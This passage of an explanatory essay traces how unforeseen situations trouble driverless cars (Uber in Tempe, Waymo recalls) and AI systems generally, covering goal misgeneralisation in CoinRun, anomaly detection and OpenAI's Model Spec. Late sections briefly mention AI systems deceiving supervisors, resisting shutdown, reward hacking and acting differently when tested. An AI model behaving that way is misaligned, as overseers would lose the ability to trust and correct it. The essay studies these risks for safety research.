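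A pedestrian crossing mid-block was an unknown unknown to the software, because its model did not include that as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber's staff knew about such pedestrians. Operators met them routinely and trained with motorised dummies that moved into the road, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. In Dietterich's nested sets, the case was inside the known universe but outside the modelled one. After the crash, Uber changed the software to include crossing mid-block as a possible goal and to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision.

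### The operational design domain

Engineers protect a driverless car from many hazards by limiting where, when and how fast it drives, and in what weather. They call these limits the operational design domain (ODD). Uber's ODD in Tempe covered mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not highways, heavy rain or snow. The software would start only on a mapped route, but the operator had to judge the weather.

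An operational design domain (ODD) makes the open world more like a closed one by restricting where and in what conditions a car drives. A car that never uses freeways, for example, doesn't have to merge at 65 mph, but it can still encounter an unexpected pedestrian on a city street.

Companies also narrow the ODD after a failure. In April 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from using faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, then began work on a permanent remedy. This kind of restriction can be imposed quickly, but it requires a map or forecast that shows the danger before the car reaches it.

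### ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. It would apply to the Tempe crash, where the sensors worked and the software did what its designers had specified. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Cases from this section, together with one invented case, fit as follows:

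| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Traffic lights without power, which the car treats as a four-way stop | A flooded road that the car detects but enters |
| Unknown | A strange vehicle that the car happens to give enough room | Two sound driving rules that conflict after a software update |

Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the car or narrowing its operational design domain (ODD). They look for unknown ones through simulation, test drives and reports from cars in service, and can then deal with those they find in the same way. They also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which means judging how much they have not found.

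In this standard, "known" means known to the developers. The pedestrian in Tempe was therefore part of a known scenario for Uber, even though she was an unknown unknown to its software.

### Waymo's recalls and the San Francisco blackout

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp-closure signs and into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to software that either put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

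The problem returned in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the state's ban, which took effect on 11 November. Waymo also suspended freeway driving elsewhere.

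Construction zones were a known hazard that the cars handled badly. Some arrangements of cones may have differed from those in the training data, but that is a gap within a known category, like the missing white dogs, rather than a missing category.

An earlier recall involved a conflict between two sensible rules. Waymo's cars were supposed to stay stopped while a school bus had its stop arm out, and to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The developers knew both rules but had missed the conflict, so this began as an unknown hazardous scenario.

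Waymo corrected the software that November. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 comes closest to an unmodelled situation. A fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's cars had a rule for dark traffic lights, but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests caused a backlog. More than 1,500 cars stalled, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo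 vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each answer takes two minutes. Four people can keep up with the average demand. If a blackout makes every car request help three times an hour, the company needs 100 people to avoid a backlog. Requesting help when uncertain is a sensible rule for one car, but it works for a fleet only if the cars don't all need help at the same time.

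Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, called the conditions unusual but foreseeable. The cars' software accounted for junctions where the traffic lights were out, and the company had handled smaller outages, but its procedures did not allow for one on this scale.

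None of these failures involved an object nobody had heard of. Recalls may give a biased picture, since a company can describe only the faults it has identified. Waymo also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so these faults exist alongside a good record on common hazards.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Developers can estimate how often a car will meet a type of situation that it has not met before. They can use the Good–Turing rule, the same one that estimates the chance of finding a new species from the species seen once. If a log contains N encounters and n₁ types seen once, then:

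chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ n₁ / N

With 30 such types in 10,000 encounters, about 0.3% of future encounters will be of unseen types. Safety also depends on how much harm those types do. If type i has probability pᵢ and does harm hᵢ, the expected harm per encounter from unseen types is the sum of pᵢhᵢ over those types, and the log contains no information about hᵢ for a type that isn't in it. Suppose almost all of the 0.3% are harmless, but one unseen type kills someone and occurs once in ten million encounters. A log of 10,000 encounters has a 0.1% chance of containing it. Random variation in the count of 30 shifts the estimate by about 0.05 percentage points, which is roughly 5,000 times the probability of the lethal type. Yet a fleet with a billion encounters a year would meet that type about 100 times a year.

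A longer log helps only slowly. The fleet needs about 30 million encounters for a 95% chance of recording the lethal type at least once, and over those encounters it would kill three people on average.

The answer also depends on what counts as a type. If Uber had logged every person on foot as "pedestrian", the woman in Tempe would have belonged to one of the most common types. She might have been the first of her type if the label had been narrower, such as "person pushing a bicycle across the road at night". Future driving must also resemble the driving in the log, so an estimate from Phoenix may not hold in San Francisco. A software release can make a familiar encounter dangerous, as it did with school buses.

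### Robust yet fragile systems

Such hazards are especially dangerous when engineers have tuned a design closely to the hazards they know. In his 2024 lecture, Dietterich called engineered systems "robust yet fragile", drawing on a theory by Jean Carlson and John Doyle. Suppose a forester can build only a few firebreaks and puts them around the campsites where most fires start. Those fires stay small, but the rest of the forest has no breaks, so a fire caused by lightning can burn all of it. Spacing the breaks evenly would contain lightning fires better, though campfires would spread further.

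Uber's one-second pause followed the same pattern. It protected against braking for false alarms, a known problem, but made the car more vulnerable when the software recognised a real emergency late.

Dietterich also cited the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats the car, its driver, the update team and the regulators as one system with several layers of control. She argues that such systems gradually become less safe under pressures such as budget cuts. In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Each layer has to detect and correct this decline in safety, and Dietterich thinks only people do so today.

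### Near misses

Near misses can reveal a lethal hazard before it kills anyone. Some are easy to detect, such as when a car passes within a metre of a cyclist despite a rule requiring two. Dietterich was more concerned with cases where a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps clear. The car measures a gap of more than two metres and records no problem, but it would have hit the pedestrian if they hadn't jumped.

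Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, gives a general definition. Take the state sₜ that actually occurred, go back k steps, change the state or the action slightly, and work out the state s′ₜ that would have followed. The event was a near miss if:

U(s′ₜ) ≪ U(sₜ)

U measures how good a state is, so the condition means that a small change would have led to a much worse state.

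This calculation requires a causal model of what the pedestrian would otherwise have done and a limit on which changes count. Two cars passing in opposite directions would collide if either swerved, so a loose limit would count every such pass as a near miss. Dietterich described the problem as under-studied.

The Austin school district documented 19 instances of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses. NPR (2025) reported that in one instance, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo recorded no collisions from the fault, so a safety measure that counted only collisions would have missed the fault.

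### High-reliability organisations

Somebody still has to act on a near miss. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied teams that do dangerous work with few accidents, in air traffic control, nuclear power plants and on the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Dietterich lists five of these teams' habits:

- They assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has seen, and treat anomalies and near misses as symptoms.
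- They are reluctant to accept a simple explanation.
- They keep track of what is happening at every moment.
- They practise containing errors, recovering from them and improvising.
- In a crisis, they give authority to whoever can solve the problem, regardless of rank.

Uber lacked the first habit. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone policy, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. It checked videos of operators infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation. A high-reliability organisation would have treated 18 cases as evidence that people stop paying attention when a car drives itself.

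Dietterich also graded AI on the tasks that these habits require:

| Task | AI alone | AI with a human team |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining them | D | D |
| Improvising a solution | F | D |

These grades predate current language models, and an F for improvising looks too harsh now that models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The C for human teams reflects poor communication. In one of Dietterich's examples, an aircraft's autopilot compensated for ice on the plane without the pilots realising. When it could no longer compensate, it returned control to them, and the plane crashed.

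Some evidence suggests that the habits can spread to new fields. Hospitals have adopted checklists and let any member of a surgical team halt an operation. At Waymo, a safety committee met the day after the five Phoenix incidents of 19 April and again the day after the seven Bay Area incidents. Both times it restricted freeway driving although nobody had been hurt, as a high-reliability organisation would after a near miss. But cars were entering closed lanes again by autumn, so Waymo was better at detecting the problem than at understanding and fixing it.

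The US Navy's flight decks were a model for this research, but good habits there did not guarantee good supervision of automated systems elsewhere in the navy. Dietterich's examples of failure include a Navy ship whose crew and Aegis defence system mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people. On another ship, the USS John McCain, the crew thought one control was operating both engines when it was operating only one, and the ship turned into the path of another vessel.

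The original studies also chose organisations with good safety records, so it is hard to know how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in extremely complex systems, however well people run them.

Driverless cars differ from a flight deck in speed and scale as well. A team cannot deliberate in the 1.2 seconds that Uber's car had left. Thousands of cars may run the same software, so one fault can appear in seven of them on the same day, but a correct fix can also reach the whole fleet within weeks. The habits therefore seem most useful between incidents, when people decide what to investigate, what to change and whether to keep the cars off the road.

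Dietterich would allow AI only where the people running it are sure to form a high-reliability organisation. This condition is hard to apply when disasters are rare, because a company can go years without an accident through good practice or luck. A regulator could instead check how the company responds to near misses, which happen often enough to examine.

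## How novel situations became an AI safety concern

Driverless-car companies study unforeseen hazards because those hazards can injure people now. Research on unknown unknowns also attracted people who worried mainly about far more capable future AI. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, began funding AI safety research with donations from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. One of its grants went to Dietterich.

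### Dietterich's 2015 grant

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports a recommended sum of $200,000 and reprints the project's plan. The plan moves from known knowns to known unknowns to unknown unknowns, as Dietterich's presidential address did in February 2016. The institute lists that address among the project's talks. AI safety funding therefore supported his version of the open-world argument before he presented it to AAAI.

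In the plan, Dietterich's team promised methods for "learning and acting safely in the presence of the unknown unknowns". For classifiers, the team would add anomaly scores to conformal prediction. For agents, it would develop methods that ruled out unsafe outcomes before maximising expected value. Suppose one route has an expected value of 10 but passes through conditions that the agent's model does not cover, while another is worth 7 and stays within familiar conditions. Dietterich's agent would take the second route, whereas an ordinary planner would take the first because its expected value is higher.

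The plan also called for systems to monitor as many variables as possible. This need not conflict with his warning that complex models need more data, because a system can monitor a variable without using it to make predictions. Colour, for example, helped to detect new insects even though the classifier did not need it.

The first results showed why new methods were needed. Conformal prediction worked very well on known classes. But when the team tested it on novel classes, the more training data one standard learning method had, the more confident it became that novel items belonged to known classes. The project later produced the guarantee by Liu and colleagues.

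After that paper appeared in 2018, Dietterich described the next step to Kumar. An agent would search ahead through the likely results of its actions, and if the search reached a state that looked alien, the agent would take a safety action and ask for help. He thought removing energy from the system, for example by slowing a car, was usually a good start, but braking hard on an icy road could cause a crash.

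### Distributional shift as a cause of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical problems that could make AI systems cause accidents. One was distributional shift, in which a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained on. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. The paper argued that people in unfamiliar situations need to recognize their own ignorance, and that machine learning systems often fail to do so.

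"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets two goals for a system trained on a distribution p₀ and used on a different one, p*. The system should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly. One method gives each training example a weight of p*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples count according to how common they will be in use. If pets appear in 2% of office images and 0.01% of training images, each training image of a pet gets a weight of 200, and a few photographs can dominate the result. The method cannot correct for pets if the training data contain none.

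Another method estimates a system's error rate without any labels. In a simple case, several models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with the same probability a (above one half), and their mistakes are independent. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Suppose two equally accurate models answer yes-or-no questions and make mistakes independently. If they agree 82% of the time, each is right 90% of the time. If agreement falls to 52% in a new setting, accuracy has fallen to 60%, and the operator can work this out without knowing any correct answers. But the method depends on the mistakes being independent. If both models mistake a twig for an insect, they agree, and the method does not detect the error.

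*Concrete Problems* raises a concern that closely resembles Dietterich's, but it cites neither him nor Horvitz. Paul Christiano, one of its authors, also had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, but this shows only a common funder. The paper does cite McCarthy, and a footnote compares the frame problem with unwanted side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase that its objective doesn't mention.

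The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of very advanced AI, included identifying ambiguous inputs in its 2016 research agenda. An input is ambiguous when the training data support more than one answer for it. In the earlier example of black dogs and pale cats, a white dog is ambiguous because "sort by colour" and "sort by shape" both fit every training photograph but give the white dog different labels. Dietterich and his colleague Alan Fern spoke on "explainable uncertainty" at a MIRI event that May, which shows that the two groups were in contact but not that either influenced the other's agenda.

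### Black Swans and anomaly alarms

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) has a clearer link to the earlier work because they share authors. Hendrycks had written two papers with Dietterich in 2019, the one on outlier exposure and another that tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures. Two of his co-authors on the 2021 paper, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*.

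Their agenda says that current systems are "often brittle in the face of real-world complexity and unknown unknowns". It calls for robustness to Black Swans, rare events with extreme effects that lie outside earlier experience. In one of its examples, a car has to obey a tilted or half-hidden stop sign, but not one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Stop signs are a class the system already has, so these cases are not new in the way that a twig is new to the insect classifier. The agenda groups rare events with unmodelled ones, though a system may already represent a rare event but have too few examples of it.

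Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed more uses for anomaly detectors. They wanted detectors to warn a system's operators, as in a high-reliability organisation, with few enough false alarms that the operators would keep paying attention. They also wanted detectors to catch malicious users, who have a reason to try strategies that nobody has seen before, and to help spot a model that is deceiving its supervisors. In this last use, the detector looks for anomalies in the AI system's own behaviour, whereas Dietterich's detector looked for them in the system's inputs.

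The same agenda describes "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant that can pay for a flight books one to the wrong city.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

Uber's software in Tempe failed because it kept misclassifying a pedestrian and so could not predict her path. An agent can also fail by pursuing the wrong aim, even when it perceives its surroundings well enough to act skilfully. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent can no longer do anything useful.

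Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

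The reward was correct throughout, but in every training level "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same 10 points. The reward therefore favoured neither, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

A plain success rate can hide this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

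| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Scripted to keep moving right | 55.50% |
| Trained with the coin always at the right | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of two possible goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that a person picked from the two | 71.70% |

The trained agent got the coin in more than half of the levels, but mostly because the coin was in its way. It did less than four percentage points better than a script that ignored coins, and that advantage may have come from avoiding monsters. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

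The last two agents used a proprietary program that explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. It produced two candidate goals, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". Even the better agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Both agents also needed experience of the changed game before the test, which an agent facing a sudden surprise would not have.

It is hard to say exactly what such an agent has learned. The agents in the original experiment had two parts, a policy that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the policy went through it and continued right in all 114 cases, even though the critic's estimates were highest at the wall. Neither part had learned to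 value the coin, and each had learned a different substitute.

To distinguish the wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco's team compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the agent was heading for some goal, and the other is that it was following fixed reactions to its surroundings. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the reward is low and, on average,

p(τ | pursuing a goal) > p(τ | fixed reactions)

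On a small grid, this test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led to the wrong destination, and a probability of about 0.07 to aimless wandering. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the diagnosis in CoinRun is based on observing the agents' behavior.

More varied training helped a great deal. Agents ignored the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco's agents kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training. Designers also have to know which two things to separate, which was easy here because the researchers had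 put the coin at the end of the level themselves.

Dietterich did not quite foresee this failure in his address. He listed misspecified goals, such as a passenger telling a driverless car to reach the airport "as soon as possible", separately from unmodelled aspects of the world. But the CoinRun reward was not misspecified, and the changed levels contained only familiar kinds of object. The CoinRun paper cites *Unsolved Problems* and the 2019 study of corrupted pictures, but its authors trace the idea to informal discussions, from 2016 or earlier, about what goals a trained system might acquire.

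### Whether a detector would notice the coin

A coin in the middle of a level is new to the agent, so an anomaly detector might flag it and let the agent ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,000 CoinRun levels in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Whenever the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained with coins in random places, supplied the next action.

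They first measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action in five ways, including a version of max logit. All five did better than never asking, but the agent seldom asked when it met the coin. It usually asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. The coin had not made the agent uncertain, because the agent's policy was to go right whether or not there was a coin.

Trinh and colleagues then ran a standard anomaly detector on what the agent saw. Running it on the raw image worked barely better than using the agent's uncertainty, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. Running it on the agent's internal features worked better, but only about as well as asking for help at random moments.

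To find out what was possible, the researchers trained two programs to decide when to ask, using the changed levels themselves. The one that received raw images asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. The one that received the agent's features asked less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges instead, which worked because many of the coins were on them. Both programs did far better than the earlier methods.

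Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. This would fit the familiarity hypothesis, since training had never required the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The evidence is indirect, though, because a program that could succeed by detecting ledges had little need to use information about coins, even if the features contained some.

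A detector that looks at the whole image may thus catch a misplaced coin, but it also has to ignore new backgrounds and monsters that don't affect the task. One that relies on the agent's own features may miss the coin because those features are part of the problem. Sometimes no input looks unusual. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the distribution of inputs can stay the same while the correct response changes. For example, a cleaning robot may move to an office that looks just like the last one, but where the staff keep important papers on the floor, and no score computed from the images alone can reveal the difference.

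### The dispute over novelty detection

People who consider novelty central to AI safety expect the problem to grow. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that future systems will work in larger and more connected environments, where feedback can produce more extreme events than today's. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Companies have an incentive to make their products fairly robust, but much less incentive to prepare for events no one has experienced. Matching human performance may not be enough, because groups of people also coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

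Goal misgeneralisation is another reason for concern about novel situations. A capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent might cause. Langosco and colleagues extend this argument to very advanced systems that might resist being shut down, though their experiments do not test it, since a CoinRun agent has no way to resist shutdown. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, makes a practical case for connecting the two fields. It matches particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems and argues that researchers can adapt methods from one field to the other.

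Others see novelty as one source of unreliability among many. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes robustness to change from having an appropriate objective, because a system can pursue the intended task and still fail to apply its skills in a new setting. It adds that a difference between training and use does not necessarily cause failure, and a larger difference does not always mean a greater risk of catastrophe. Repainting every wall in an office would change nearly every image a cleaning robot receives but might do no harm, while a single unfamiliar bottle could be dangerous.

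*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) argues that disasters can also happen without novelty, in an unchanging environment, when people or systems misjudge how likely or how harmful an event is. For example, a planner might treat a flood that comes once in 100 years as one that comes once in 10,000. An anomaly detector would not correct this error, because the flood is already in the planner's model.

*Concrete Problems* may offer the best argument for this side. Its first two problems are side effects and reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Amodei and colleagues note that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can cover its camera without being confused by anything new. Dietterich himself told Kumar that the big risk with AI is the same as with any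 software, "that we build the wrong system".

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a dangerous failure would begin with something recognisably new. A system with a wrong objective can fail dangerously without encountering anything new. In CoinRun, the sign of novelty was visible in the image, so a good enough detector could have given a warning. The sceptics are right that such a detector would not address most of the problems in *Concrete Problems*. But "ordinary reliability" is a poor description of goal misgeneralisation, because reliability usually improves with skill, and a more skilful CoinRun agent would reach the wrong end of the level more often.

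### Judgment where instructions run out

Written instructions for today's language models cannot cover every situation, for the same reason that nobody can list every condition for starting a car. OpenAI acknowledges this in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI now wants them to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

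Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete old files, and one is the only copy of a contract, which the instructions don't mention. An assistant that follows the request literally would delete it, while one that considers why people tidy their folders would keep it or ask. Dietterich's proposed agent would detect an unfamiliar state and call for help. Under OpenAI's approach, the model tries to work out what the user would want, which is more useful when it gets this right but makes its mistakes harder to check.

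The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, to infer what people intend. Some rules remain fixed, since minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries as well as considering foreseeable consequences. Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, so the model is still expected to disclose known unknowns where it can.

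Writing down an aim for a model does not show that the model has learned it. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec, and that the company is exploring new training methods.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version broadly similar to the old one, which he thought solid. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers" and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. CoinRun suggests why this could matter. A coin at the end of the level could not separate "get the coin" from "go right", and an example likewise cannot show which principle a model should learn if several principles give the same answer. Examples in which the principles conflict would be more informative, but people are also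 most likely to disagree about them.

Developers can test a model's judgment on cases kept out of its training, but a model that suspects it is being tested may act differently in real use, which makes its behaviour there harder to predict.
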